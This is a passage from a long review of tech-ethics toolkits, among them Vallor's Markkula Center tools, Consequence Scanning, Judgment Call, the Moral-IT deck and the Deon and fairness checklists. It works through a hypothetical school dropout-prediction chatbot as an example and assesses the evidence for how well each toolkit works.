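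In an ethical post-mortem, a team asks why the project failed, which causes combined, what is new in the lesson, which procedures could have prevented the failure and what must change. A pre-mortem takes place before anything has gone wrong. The team assumes that the project has failed and asks:

- How could it fail for ethical reasons?
- Which causes would most likely combine?
- What blind spots would lead us there?
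- Why would we fail to act?
- Why would we choose the wrong action?
- Which checks would make failure less likely?

The fourth and fifth questions are unusual because they are about the team itself. A team can predict a harm without knowing why it would let that harm happen.

Players saw Project Echo, a game made by the online games company Company B, as a money-grab that shut out people with less to spend. The game also encouraged behaviour that led to harm online and offline, and its portrayals of some social groups offended many. In the post-mortem, the company learned that staff had anticipated every one of these problems at several points. Poor communication between the creative, technical and marketing teams had kept anyone from dealing with them, and incentives meant to promote team cohesion had discouraged people from raising concerns. The company then required creative and production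 leaders to hold a joint pre-mortem before production starts, which must cover ethical failures and explicitly call them that.

This is an odd example for a kit that trains judgement, because Company B's staff had judged correctly but had no way to get their judgement acted on. Vallor plainly knows this, and much of the toolkit is about responsibilities and rewards, but a workshop to practise spotting risks would not have saved Project Echo.

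### Tool 3: expanding the ethical circle

Vallor names three reasons why well-meaning teams overlook people. The first is groupthink, in which members of a close team start to think alike. The second is a "bubble", in which colleagues have such similar lives that none of them can see what they are missing. The third is what Vallor calls the "Friedman Fallacy", after the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that a company's only moral duty is to maximise profit for shareholders within the law.

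The exercise is a set of questions about who matters and how the team knows what they want:

- Whose interests and values have we assumed without asking?
- Who will the product affect directly, and who indirectly?
- Who might use it unexpectedly, or for another purpose?
- Who is at substantial risk of harm, and have they given meaningful consent?
- Who would never buy it but might have strong opinions about it?

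Company C is designing an app to help young people with autism in social situations. The team is enthusiastic, but none of them is autistic. While answering the questions, they realise they have assumed that autistic people want such an app, so they invite young autism activists and care professionals to talk. They find that many of their ideas were stereotypes, some from films and television. They also hear about privacy and safety risks, and learn that many autistic people don't see autism as a problem for technology to solve and would like other people to be more accommodating. The team finds some features that many users would welcome and goes ahead, continuing the conversation through testing and marketing.

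This tool corrects a weakness in the other exercises, since colleagues who share a blind spot can miss the same risks however long they sweep for them. It is also harder to do, because the chatbot team would need to talk to pupils, including some close to leaving school, who may be the hardest to recruit. The team also chooses whom to invite, and if it consults only keen pupils recommended by headteachers, it will hear that the chatbot is useful.

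### The remaining four tools

Case-based analysis lets a team learn from earlier cases instead of starting from nothing each time. The team finds cases like its own, lists the similarities and differences, studies what people did and what happened, and decides which lessons apply. Company D, which is designing a virtual assistant for executives, compares four earlier assistants, including one that failed and one that never reached the market. Concerns about products for children don't apply, but data security is a greater concern because executives handle sensitive business. The workshop slides suggest that a company keep a library of cases that includes successes.

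The tool called "Remembering the ethical benefits of creative work" is meant to motivate teams. A team asks why it is building the product, whether society will be better off with it and what it would sacrifice to do it properly. In one example, Company E notices that its staff have become cynical despite strong profits. Its leaders change some policies before they call a meeting about values, and an outside firm surveys employees anonymously. Vallor warns that the exercise can turn into self-congratulation, which seems the most likely result if leaders skip the policy changes.

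The toolkit includes an exercise on abuse called "Think about the terrible people". The team asks who would want to steal, hack or weaponise the product, who would use it with "alarming stupidity", and what in the design rewards these people. In one example, Company F considers putting tracking devices in children's shirt collars. Its designers realise that some parents would use the trackers as an excuse to leave small children alone, that predators could follow the signals, and that anyone could hide a tracker in a partner's collar. They shelve the project until they can restrict it to proper uses.

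Closing the loop means collecting evidence about a product's ethical effects and making someone responsible for acting on it. Vallor insists that the usual measures are inadequate for this. High user engagement with the company's chatbot, for instance, does not show whether pupils are better off. Company G has a channel for reporting ethical effects, and local organisations use it to warn that people are exploiting a product to attack an ethnic minority. A trained manager gathers a team, and a vice-president orders an update that suspends the feature in that region. Vallor calls the opposite "ethics vaporware", where a company has a values statement, an ethics officer and compulsory training but no formal system for rewarding ethical practice.

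Vallor made up all seven companies, and the exercise works in every story. Company D avoids a public relations disaster "for the modest cost of a planned team exercise". The stories are good instructions because they show who attends, when, and what a useful finding looks like, but they are not evidence about results. A story about a company that ran every exercise and still released a harmful product would have been instructive.

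### From idea to feedback

Vallor, Green and Raicu (2018), in *Ethics in Tech Practice*, place the tools in an ordinary design process.

| Stage | Ordinary work | Ethical tools |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Technical and market research | Case-based analysis of similar products |
| Sketch | Early storyboards | Expanding the circle |
| Feasibility | Technical risk scan | Risk sweep; pre-mortem |
| Prototype | Build | Remembering the benefits; expanding the circle |
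| Design | Code that users see | Expanding the circle; terrible people |
| Development | Code behind the scenes | Terrible people; remembering the benefits |
| Testing | Trials with users | Expanding the circle; pre-mortem |
| Release | Launch and marketing | Closing the loop; terrible people |
| Feedback | Customer support | Expanding the circle; closing the loop |

That makes sixteen uses of the tools in nine stages. Expanding the circle comes up five times, each time with a different question. At the prototype stage the team asks whom the product will not work for, and at testing it asks whether the test group is too friendly. The risk sweep appears only once, so a company that wants to copy Company A would have to add three more sweeps.

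Vallor and colleagues call the workflow a quick sketch and expect companies to adapt it. Time is the main obstacle. If each use took an hour, a team of eight would need 128 working hours for one product, not counting training or interviews with outsiders. A team could fit that into a year-long project. But many software teams release changes every week, and the workflow has no rule for deciding which changes need another round.

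### A pre-mortem for the school chatbot

The chatbot team imagines that two years have passed and the product has failed for ethical reasons. It then works backwards to find the chain of events that led to the failure. A data scientist trained the score on attendance records in which a term in hospital looks the same as a term of truancy. A designer replaced the list of reasons with a single red number, because teachers in the trials found it quicker to read. A salesperson told headteachers that the score was reliable. When a mother complained, the support desk filed her message under account problems, since its form had no better category.

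None of these would stop a launch, but together they explain why the girl from the Ethical OS session scores high for years after an illness and why nobody at the company ever hears of her.

The team then looks for its own likely failures. It has a blind spot because only teachers took part in the trials. It would fail to act because each department would assume that another had checked, and it might choose the wrong action by hiding scores from parents, which would stop the complaints but leave the error in place. So the team separates illness from other absences, shows the reasons beside the score again, and names one person who receives complaints about the score and can switch it off. An Ethical OS scenario might have described the girl's case, but through the pre-mortem the team also identifies the four ordinary decisions that led to it.

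### Where two lenses disagree

In the next, harder problem, the team discovers that late-night messages about trouble at home predict which pupils will leave school early better than anything in the homework record. If the score used these messages, schools would identify thirty pupils a year whom they now miss.

The case for using the messages is strong through the utilitarian lens, because thirty young people might stay in education and the company already stores the text. Through the rights lens, the company should not use the messages, because the pupils wrote in confidence to what they took for a homework helper and did not agree to this use. The company would be treating them as a means to a better prediction, even if the prediction is for their benefit.

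The utilitarian and rights-based views move closer together with more thought. A careful utilitarian also counts the pupils who will stop confiding once they find out, although Vallor and colleagues admit that a technology's effects often spread too widely to add up. Someone who defends rights carefully accepts that adults have a duty to a child in danger as well as to respect privacy. The team could ask pupils for permission, but those in the worst trouble might be the least likely to give it. If the team then reaches ten pupils instead of thirty, it still has to decide whether reaching the other twenty matters more than keeping pupils' confidences.

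The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics acknowledges that the Framework's lenses may give different answers, and the Framework has no rule for choosing between them. Kwan and colleagues leave the user to balance them and deny that an "ethics algorithm" exists. In the slides, Vallor and colleagues tell participants that moral theories help them show their "moral math", a phrase borrowed from the ethicist Patrick Lin. Two teams could therefore use the method correctly and reach opposite decisions.

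Leaving out a formula for weighing the lenses is philosophically reasonable, since philosophers don't agree on how to weigh rights against welfare, and a formula would only hide that choice in its weights. The omission is more worrying in a company, where a team under pressure can try the lenses one by one until it finds one that permits what the sales department wanted. Users are supposed to apply all six, and a team that does this honestly will at least know whose rights it has set aside and can record it.

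Kwan and colleagues also state a modest goal for the Framework, which is to help people make decisions that fit their values and that they are less likely to regret. A founder who sees nothing wrong with mining what children say in confidence may do so and still meet this goal.

### Use in companies and classrooms

Google is the best-documented corporate user. Omidyar Network reports that the Center tried out some of the materials in a workshop at X, a research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, before the 2018 release. Paula Goldman, speaking for the funder, called the grant an "experimental intervention" with engineers at large companies. In December 2018, Google announced staff training that drew on Ethics in Technology Practice and said more than 100 employees had tried it.

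Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes the course, "Tech Ethics in Practice", as modelled on the Center's materials. Google added case studies, contacts for advice and its own AI Principles. It later reversed those principles, according to All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act*. By the time of the update, about 200 people had taken the course in person, including more than fifty senior leaders, whose version covered incentives and performance measures. Google was also preparing a four-part video course and hoped thousands would take it by the end of 2019. In July 2020 Business Insider carried a report that over 800 employees had taken the Tech Ethics training. That is well below the thousands Google hoped for, unless the figure excludes people who watched the videos.

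A different Google course, an hour of online training on the company's own principles and internal procedures, grew much faster. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) reports that more than 10,000 employees had taken it, and *An update on our work in responsible innovation* puts the number at more than 32,000 by 2022. These figures don't measure how many people were trained with the Markkula materials. The later update also reports that Google cut the four-part Tech Ethics course to one part after feedback from staff.

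Vallor's theory depends on repeated practice. The shorter version may be a better course, but a single session of self-study can teach people the vocabulary of ethics without making ethical reflection a habit. Google reports attendance, but not whether the training helped anyone notice more ethical problems or changed any product. It attributes product decisions, such as holding back a general facial recognition service in 2018, to a separate review system led by senior executives.

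Evidence from other companies is thinner. Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, write that the Center has run the workshop for many organisations, large and small, but name none of them in that passage. They also cite a World Economic Forum case study in which Microsoft's practices matched the Center's sixteen best practices well. The match does not show that Microsoft adopted the Center's practices, and the Center co-wrote the case study.

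Google also had an education team to adapt the material. A small company would have to add its own principles and write two case studies, which the sample slides leave blank. Someone would then have to lead a room of engineers through a disagreement between rights and welfare without announcing the answer. The licence permits only non-commercial use without alterations, and the Center asks companies to email for permission to use or modify the slides.

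Teachers can use these tools more easily because a class already has a leader and a timetable. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *An Ethical Decision-Making Framework* advises printing the Framework as a handout for discussions of computing cases. Guerrero's *Identifying Project Risks* gives student teams more concrete questions for their final engineering projects. Students check, for example, whether a structure must bear human weight and whether the information they collect could help someone find a victim of domestic violence. A beginner can answer such questions without knowing any moral theory, but a fixed list will miss risks its writer did not think of.

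### The 2023 handbook

In June 2023 the Center launched the Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture with support from the Vatican (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2023). The institute's first product was Flahaux and colleagues' handbook for executives and managers. Its diagnosis differs from the Center's in 2018. Flahaux and colleagues attribute the failure of ethics programmes partly to missing skills and knowledge, but also to leaders who make symbolic gestures and then prioritise a quick launch.

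They propose a management system for the whole company. Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023), in *An Overview of the Five Stages of the ITEC Roadmap*, set out the order of work and the person in charge of each stage:

1. The chief executive, or an ethics champion with the chief executive's full support, gets the board to commit and issues a policy.
2. The champion assesses current practice, perhaps through anonymous interviews.
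3. The champion defines the rules and processes that the company needs.
4. The head of human resources plans and carries out changes to the culture, while the head of product development does the same for the way the company designs and supports products.
5. The champion monitors performance and keeps improving the system.

The 2018 materials now appear as resources for the product half of stage four. Each stage ends with an exit checklist, which is surprising because the slides state that the tools "are not exercises in 'checking the boxes'". The product checklist has ten items, with columns for an owner and a target date. Most are about whether the company has defined a process or appointed someone, and a company could complete them all without improving anyone's judgement. But the checklists are for managers who are building the system, and they do need to know what is missing.

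The handbook is also more cautious about challenging the pursuit of profit. Vallor dismissed the duty to put shareholders first as a fallacy, whereas Flahaux and colleagues describe it as the basis of the law that governs most corporations, and look for ways to behave ethically within it. An executive is more likely to listen to this approach, but the chatbot company would get less support from it if an honest review concluded that the company should give up a profitable score.

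The materials have changed little since. In October 2026 the home page of the Markkula Center's *Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture (ITEC)* showed no newer edition of the handbook and still linked to the 2018 materials. Some parts no longer match, as the sample slides have five lenses and omit care ethics, which the Framework and the lens guide include as a sixth. A trainer who uses the slides should add care ethics, particularly for a product in which children confide.

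## Cards, games and short team meetings

In Vallor's story of Project Echo, staff had foreseen every problem with the game, but nobody dealt with them. The designers of Consequence Scanning, a short meeting from the non-profit Doteveryone, think real teams are often in a similar position, because different people each know part of what could go wrong but have no regular time to say so. On this view, a kit should be brief and sociable, and a team should use it at several points in a product's development.

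The main evidence comes from *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a survey of 1,010 people in technology jobs in the UK. It found that 28% of respondents, and 59% of those working in AI, had seen a decision about a product that they felt could harm people or society. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents wanted more opportunity to think about the effects of their products, and 78% wanted practical resources. They relied mostly on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches.

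Only 10% of respondents who had seen a worrying decision did nothing about it, so the survey doesn't quite show that people have no chance to speak. About half told a colleague, and 47% went to a manager or the human resources department. Doteveryone, which published the survey, adds that 79% of those who reported a concern had it resolved satisfactorily. If speaking up works that well, companies should make it easier. But people may speak up mainly when they expect a manager to listen, so the rate could be lower for those who kept quiet. The survey also misses problems that nobody noticed. Doteveryone had just released a kit of the kind respondents said they wanted when it published the survey.

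### Consequence Scanning

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* divides the meeting into eight steps:

1. Explain the focus and post up the intended consequences.
2. Ask what the intended and unintended consequences are, and let everyone write answers in silence.
3. Post up the answers and group similar ones together.
4. Allow more quiet time, so that people can add ideas prompted by other people's notes.
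5. Sort the consequences into "act", "influence" and "monitor".
6. Ask which consequences the team wants to focus on and which it wants to mitigate. Everyone votes at once with dots.
7. Discuss what the team can act on, look for quick wins and assign responsibilities.
8. Thank everyone.

The silence and the simultaneous vote are useful because junior staff commit to a view before they hear what the boss thinks. Digital Catapult explains that people in the room can act on the first group of consequences and can influence the second through their contacts. The third group is beyond their control, but they should understand and monitor it. Digital Catapult also recommends inviting colleagues from outside the core team, such as security, sales and customer service staff.

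Doteveryone wants teams to hold the meeting when they first conceive a product, when they plan its roadmap and when they create features. Teams record their answers in a log, then add them to the backlog, their list of outstanding work. Salesforce, a business software company, says in *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* that it uses the method. In its *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*, participants write down the intended consequences before they arrive, which saves time in the meeting.

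In 2023 the GOV.UK Forms team, which helps British government services make online forms, published an account of its session. The team was preparing to open its platform to more users. Two facilitators ran the one-hour workshop, and colleagues who couldn't attend added notes to a shared online board. Afterwards the team sorted the main themes into things to solve now, next or later, and wrote action tickets. The account doesn't cover what happened to the tickets.

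The team found that an hour of activities left too little time for discussion and suggested splitting the session into several workshops. It also found that the method works best on a narrow question about a well-defined idea and is "not that useful with new and undefined ideas". This conflicts with Doteveryone's advice to hold a session at the very start. A sensible compromise would be to wait until a team can describe one feature and its users.

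### A session on the school chatbot

The homework chatbot's team plans a weekly email to each form tutor listing the pupils whose risk scores have risen. The team books an hour and invites people from support, sales and legal. The product manager posts the intended consequence, that tutors will talk to struggling pupils sooner, and everyone writes in silence.

During the second quiet period, the support agent's note about forwarded emails reminds the salesperson of something a headteacher said. After the sorting and voting, the log might look like this.

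| Consequence | Who raised it | Category | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence notes from parents reach the system two days late, so a pupil who was ill on Friday looks like a truant on Monday | Engineer | Act | The engineer moves the email to Wednesday |
| Tutors forward the email to staff who don't teach the pupil | Support agent | Act | The designer replaces the names with a link to a secure page |
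| Headteachers use the lists to compare tutors | Salesperson | Influence | The salesperson raises it with three schools before launch |
| The education ministry asks schools to report the scores | Lawyer | Monitor | The lawyer checks for new proposals each term |
| Tutors notice quiet pupils whom they used to overlook | Researcher | Act | The researcher asks tutors in the trial whether this happens |

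This example is the best case for the method. The engineer had known about the late absence notes for months but had never connected them with truancy, because nobody had asked how the data would affect a child. In an hour, the team came up with two fixes and assigned a person to each, without needing training in moral philosophy or a scenario set ten years in the future.

The session also has gaps. The GOV.UK team recommends a narrow focus, but because this session focused on the email, nobody asked whether the score should exist. Dot voting favours worries that many people share, so a rare but terrible outcome that only the researcher understands may get one dot. A team can have good reason to put a problem under "influence" or "monitor", but it can also leave a difficult one there indefinitely. The salesperson, for instance, has little reason to press headteachers on a use of the lists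 that they like.

### Judgment Call

In Microsoft's Judgment Call, players write product reviews from a stakeholder's point of view. The team chooses a product and lists its stakeholders: people who use it directly, people it affects indirectly and people who can't use it. According to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, each player then draws a star rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, and writes a review to match.

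A player on the chatbot team who draws two stars, a parent and transparency might write, "It's good on fractions, but the school had known for a year that my son might drop out, and I found out at a parents' evening." A player who draws five stars, a hacker and privacy has to explain why a hacker would enjoy breaking into the chatbot.

The random rating forces people to argue against their own opinion of the product. It also protects them, because a nervous employee can write a damning review and attribute it to the cards. In *Responsible innovation*, Microsoft argues for the game on the grounds that many people instinctively avoid conflict and that games can create a safe space for hard conversations.

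IoF2020's *Review Break Game Rules*, an adaptation for smart farming, describes play in more detail. Three to eight people, ideally from different departments, play for 60 to 90 minutes, and each writes two or three reviews. One player shuffles the reviews and hands them out so that people read each other's work aloud. In a sample game about sensors that track wine shipments, a small trader complains that joining the system costs too much and that nobody has settled who will handle the problems it reveals. The complaint is believable, and an engineer might not think of it because the sensor itself works.

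The group wins if it has a rich discussion and considers next steps. At the end, the players "could" give the reviews to whoever is responsible for developing the product. The rules don't require that person to do anything with them.

### The Moral-IT deck

The Moral-IT deck is much larger than Ethical Explorer's. Like an ordinary pack, it has 52 cards in four suits, which cover security, ethics, privacy and law (Urquhart and Craigon, 2020, *The Moral-IT Deck*). Each card has a question about a topic such as location privacy or power asymmetry. The aces have odder questions, such as what is most embarrassing about the technology. Players can use blank cards to add missing topics.

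Players lay the cards on a board in this order:

1. They describe the technology and name one main ethical risk.
2. They choose about five cards closely connected with that risk.
3. They rank these cards by importance and write down their reasons.
4. Under each one, they place cards or notes for possible safeguards.
5. They note what would make each safeguard difficult to introduce.

The last step is useful because the team at least finds out early which of its good intentions are unrealistic. The chatbot team might choose "Participation" as a safeguard and propose that pupils help decide how teachers see the score. It would then have to write underneath that schools may refuse to let pupils miss lessons for this, or that the company has no budget for it.

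Urquhart and Craigon tested the deck with five groups, totalling 20 people, in workshops that averaged two and a half hours. Many participants struggled at first because nearly every card seemed relevant. To cope, some clustered related cards and treated each cluster as one risk. Others divided the pack, sorted their own share and then negotiated over the final five. Others compared cards in pairs. Members of the software group, for example, weighed data security against location privacy and thought location privacy might be more specific to their product. Because each person had cards to present, it was harder for one person to dominate.

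These are useful observations about how people handle a deck, but they don't show that the cards helped anyone find more risks. The designers tested their own product and had no comparison group working without cards. Sixteen of the 20 participants were academics, who may be more comfortable than a product team with a long discussion of proportionality. The session also lasted two and a half hours, which is too long for a short team meeting.

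### Stanford's five templates

Stanford University's current *Ethics Toolkit*, by Travaglianti and Both, arranges five worksheet templates in three phases. A team can choose which ones to use.

| Phase | Template | What the user writes |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Future Story | A history of the product, looking back from the future, with its benefits, harms, later impacts and remedies |
| Explore | Impacts Explorer | An action, its effects, their secondary effects and the values these promote or damage |
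| Explore | Ethics Frame | One page on values, benefits, harms, who is affected and what to do |
| Evaluate | Ethics Gauge | Ratings for a series of statements about benefit and harm |
| Decide | Weighing Options | Two courses of action, with the effects of each on society and on the organisation |

A separate set of cards explains values such as well-being and justice. The early templates resemble exercises in other kits. Future Story is somewhat like a pre-mortem, and the Impacts Explorer is somewhat like the Futures Wheel.

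Weighing Options is the most distinctive. The chatbot team could use it to compare keeping the score with dropping it, and would have to write down that dropping it protects pupils but may lose the company its best selling point. If an exercise covers only the effects on society, the team will be left to discuss the lost selling point at a later meeting, where they will probably give it priority. The template gives no rule for weighing a lost sale against a pupil's privacy.

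Travaglianti, a researcher, and Both, a designer, made the toolkit at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society with money from the Project Liberty Institute. They invite users to describe how they have used it, but they report no trials.

### Who speaks and who must act

The four designs differ most in what remains when people leave the room.

| Design | Who speaks | What prompts them | What they write down | Who must act |
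|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence Scanning | The team and invited colleagues, after writing alone | Three questions | A log of sorted consequences | People named in the final discussion |
| Judgment Call | Players, first in the role of a stakeholder | A rating, a stakeholder and a principle | Reviews on index cards | Nobody in particular |
| Moral-IT deck | Players, often presenting their own share of the cards | Questions on 52 cards | Ranked risks, safeguards and obstacles | Nobody in particular |
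| Stanford's toolkit | Whoever fills in the templates | Headings and rating scales | Worksheets with proposed actions | Nobody in particular |

A company that wants changes to its product should therefore start with Consequence Scanning, or add its last two steps to one of the others. Quiet writing helps a shy person raise an ordinary worry, but someone who thinks the whole product is a mistake may need the protection of playing a role in a game to say so. *Power and Play* (Widder and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether that protection holds when the manager is also playing, using three company teams and a group of activists.

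### AI agents as fellow players

Role-play needs a facilitator and players with different perspectives, and a class of engineering students may have neither. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill both roles with AI agents. These agents joined the discussion, whereas other researchers have used AI to write stories of harm for people to read.

The researchers recruited 45 science and engineering undergraduates and put them in 15 groups of three. Each group met in a classroom and typed into a shared chat with four AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model. One agent ran the discussion by keeping time, assigning turns and summarising. The other three played fellow students, each with a different concern: marginalised people for the social welfare student, duties for the philosophy student, and practicality for the engineering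 student.

The students imagined they were the engineers of a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. For an hour they followed the stages of Judgment Call, listing stakeholders, writing reviews in role, identifying problems and proposing solutions. They rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after.

Both parts of that rating rose sharply. The effect size, which measures a change against how much people vary, was 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Students credited much of this to the stages on stakeholders and reviews. One student, who had written that everyone indirectly affected was a stakeholder, understood the task better after an agent suggested a pedestrian in the street.

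The scores are less impressive than they look, because students rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Most people would feel better at this after an hour of listing consequences. Seo and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge that novelty could explain some of the gain. They also measured the gain immediately afterwards, so it may have faded by the following week. A stronger test would give students an unfamiliar product and count the problems they found.

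The findings about the conversation itself are more useful. Students rated their human classmates above every agent for contribution, diversity of views and influence. Yet they put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the agents, when an even spread across the three agents and two classmates would have been 60%. They felt it was less rude to question a machine. The agents tended to agree with whatever the students proposed, which kept the debate shallow, and strict turn-taking made it hard to pursue one idea.

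That is a serious side effect for a kit meant to get people talking to each other. Seo and colleagues suggest making the agents argue back and asking students to respond to a classmate before they turn to the AI. It might be simpler to keep the AI timekeeper, whose summaries students liked, and let people argue with each other.

### Invented users

All these designs assume that the participants already have the knowledge they need. They do know about late absence notes, but they know much less about how it feels to be a fifteen-year-old with a high risk score. An engineer who plays that pupil can only draw on an engineer's idea of one. The team in Vallor's story about the autism app discovered its stereotypes only by talking to outsiders, and a role-play beforehand would probably have repeated them.

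The risk is greater because role-play can feel like consultation. One student in Seo and colleagues' study kept wondering whether the social welfare student would be satisfied with a solution. That is a good habit, but the social welfare student was a character the researchers had written. Consequence Scanning doesn't use invented roles, but Digital Catapult's list of participants doesn't include the public either. The "user representatives" it recommends are colleagues in research and design.

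Microsoft concedes most of this. Its designers say that Judgment Call does not replace user research and that a team's moral imagination depends on its members' experience. They released the game with Community Jury, in which people affected by a product put questions to the team behind it, deliberate with a neutral moderator and help devise solutions. Microsoft recommends allowing at least an hour and a half to three hours for a jury session and choosing jurors who reflect the diversity of the community.

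That is a good answer if teams do both. The game needs a pack of cards and a free afternoon, while the jury needs recruitment, a moderator and a company willing to show strangers an unfinished product. A busy team will therefore be tempted to stop after the game. In October 2024 Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit page listed Judgment Call, Community Jury and a third exercise, harms modelling, but by May 2026 Microsoft listed only harms modelling of the three. Teams inside the company may still use the others, but a developer who consults the page won't find them there.

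Urquhart and Craigon respond to a related criticism, that any deck reflects its authors' values, and cite earlier complaints that similar cards favoured Western liberal ideas such as privacy and autonomy. They reply that their cards are a starting point which players can reject, and that blank cards let players fill gaps. Some participants looked for a card on consent and found none. But a blank card only helps players who know what is missing, and the people most likely to know may be outside the company.

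### When the game is no longer new

People may talk freely in a first session partly because it breaks their routine. By the tenth, they may post the same few worries and go back to work.

The designers expect the tools to become more useful with repetition, not less. Microsoft compares moral imagination to a muscle that takes time to build. A designer in the Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning* likens the method to a board game that people can play straight from the instructions but need several rounds to play well. Consequence Scanning also resembles an agile team's other meetings, so it depends less on surprise than a game does. Repetition could weaken Judgment Call more, though its random hands help. Its five ratings, six principles and ten stakeholders give 300 possible combinations, and players discussing one homework chatbot would run out of things to say well before they had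 used them all.

Neither side has much evidence. Urquhart and Craigon ran one workshop with each group, and Seo and colleagues did not follow participants beyond the first session. A company could easily find out by keeping its logs and checking whether people still raised new problems in the fifth meeting.

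## Checklists and impact assessment forms

A checklist has the same items every time a team uses it, whereas the results of a Consequence Scanning meeting depend on who attends and what they happen to think of.

DrivenData, which makes the Deon checklist, argues in *An ethics checklist for data scientists* that a checklist's main benefit is keeping people with pressing deadlines from overlooking important work. A checklist also makes omissions visible. If nobody in a meeting mentions deleting old data, there is no record of the omission, but an empty box beside "Data retention plan" stays in the file, where a manager, customer or auditor who wasn't at the meeting can see it and ask about it.

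Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) recount in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that other fields have used checklists for much longer, with mixed results. When hospitals introduced surgical checklists, surgeons initially refused to use them, but nurses came to feel more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons became more likely to listen. In aviation, misuse of checklists led to a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Pilots skipped items, or ran several together, when they thought another check covered the same thing. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to how their crews worked.

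Pilots and surgeons mainly use checklists to remember steps that nobody disputes. Ethics has few such steps, so Madaio and colleagues look instead to structural engineering, where a checklist confirms that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including some that nobody could have listed in advance. This kind of checklist suits the homework chatbot better. However, there is little research on whether engineering checklists work, and they have less evidence behind them than those used in aviation and surgery.

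### Three tests

Toolkit makers use the word "checklist" loosely. Three tests help to separate a checklist from a reflection exercise, which is a structured task that asks people to think or talk about consequences and has no single correct answer:

1. Can someone outside the team verify that an item is done?
2. Does the work leave a record?
3. Can an unfinished item stop a release?

An outsider can check a team's answer to "Has the team set a date for deleting each pupil's records?" by looking up the date. "Could these records harm a pupil in later life?" may well be the better question, but an outsider cannot verify that a team has dealt with it, because the team could say it had finished after discussing it for a minute or for a day.

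Most of the questions in the Ethical OS checklist are of the second kind. Omidyar Network described its risk zones as areas for a team to "start considering now", and nobody can verify that a team has considered something. Explore AI Ethics has students tick the questions that seem relevant and then try to answer one, so a tick means that a question applies, not that anyone has dealt with it. A team can also launch without answering any of the questions. Ethical OS may still be a good exercise, but a company shouldn't count it as a control on releases.

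Users of the Ministry of Justice tool start from a fixed list of risks and then discuss how their own service might lead to each one. Its designers adjusted the scoring so that teams can't settle on a neutral result. They see the tool as similar to Consequence Scanning but more structured, and ideally want teams to use both.

### A checklist in the project folder

Deon is a small program that gives data scientists an ethics checklist. A single command writes the questions into a text file called ETHICS.md, which the data scientist keeps in the same folder as the code. DrivenData recommends running it at the start of a project, before there is any analysis to defend.

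The default list has 21 items, as the Ethical OS checklist does, but these cover data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. Several are easy to verify, such as whether the team has a plan for deleting data, whether it has compared error rates across groups, and whether it can switch the model off. Others are harder to verify. Four begin "Have we considered", and a team could honestly tick those after a short chat. DrivenData deliberately wrote most items as prompts for discussion, since no general list could specify which variable a team should remove from its model. Teams can delete items, mark them as not applicable or write their own list.

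Deon therefore does well on the second test and passes the first on some items. It fails the third, because nothing happens if the boxes stay empty. DrivenData offers a badge that a project can display to encourage others, but its instructions don't require anyone to answer the questions first.

The rule for adding an item to the default list is stricter. Whoever proposes one must supply a published example of real harm that followed when people neglected the principle. DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs the checklist questions with such cases, and with others in which people handled a trade-off well. The rule keeps speculation out of the list, but it also means that a new kind of harm can't be added until it has hurt someone. A team with an unfamiliar product would do well to use Deon alongside a foresight exercise. Deon has an item that would prompt the chatbot team to plan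 for deleting pupils' records, but none on whether the dropout score should exist.

### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

Madaio and colleagues thought that AI ethics checklists might fail as early aviation checklists had, because few of their designers had involved the people who would use them. They designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through 14 interviews and then 27 workshops in two rounds. In the workshops, participants put sticky notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard for their teams.

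Many participants said fairness work happened when the right person noticed a problem. People who kept raising such problems suffered socially, and one participant spoke of being "the annoying squeaky wheel". A designer wanted everyone to have a "big red button", as in software security, that they could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. A product manager said that when time runs short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes." These people hoped a checklist would remind them of fairness problems and give them permission to raise them.

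Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist* has six stages, from envisioning a system to monitoring it after launch, and suggests that teams work through each one at meetings they already hold, such as design reviews. At most stages, the team checks its plans for potential harm to particular groups, seeks outside opinions and makes revisions. If it can't remove a harm, it should "document why" and "consider aborting development". In the first stage, the team also considers whether the system should exist at all, and who would gain or lose power from it.

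The checklist's instruction to document produces a record, and its instruction about aborting at least raises the option of stopping, although it gives nobody the authority to do so. The checklist is by design weakest on verification. It sets no numerical thresholds and leaves teams to define their own fairness criteria, because some participants feared that a list with targets would be easy to game.

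A sensible checklist needs both measurable and open-ended items, because each kind has a weakness. Anyone can verify a measurable item such as "error rates differ by less than five percentage points", but a team can also satisfy it by choosing which groups to compare. An open-ended item such as "scrutinise the design for potential harms" has no number to game, but nobody can tell afterwards how hard the team looked.

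Participants expected particular trouble with items that called for the views of affected groups, because they lacked both the resources and the methods to get them. They also expected trouble with monitoring fairness after launch, which teams didn't do even when they already tracked revenue and speed. The researchers kept both kinds of item in the list.

The 2020 study records practitioners' hopes and fears about the checklist, not the results of using it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues came a little closer to real use in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), by asking 13 practitioners at seven organisations to adapt the fairness checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before and one had used Deon, so much of this evidence is still about expectations.

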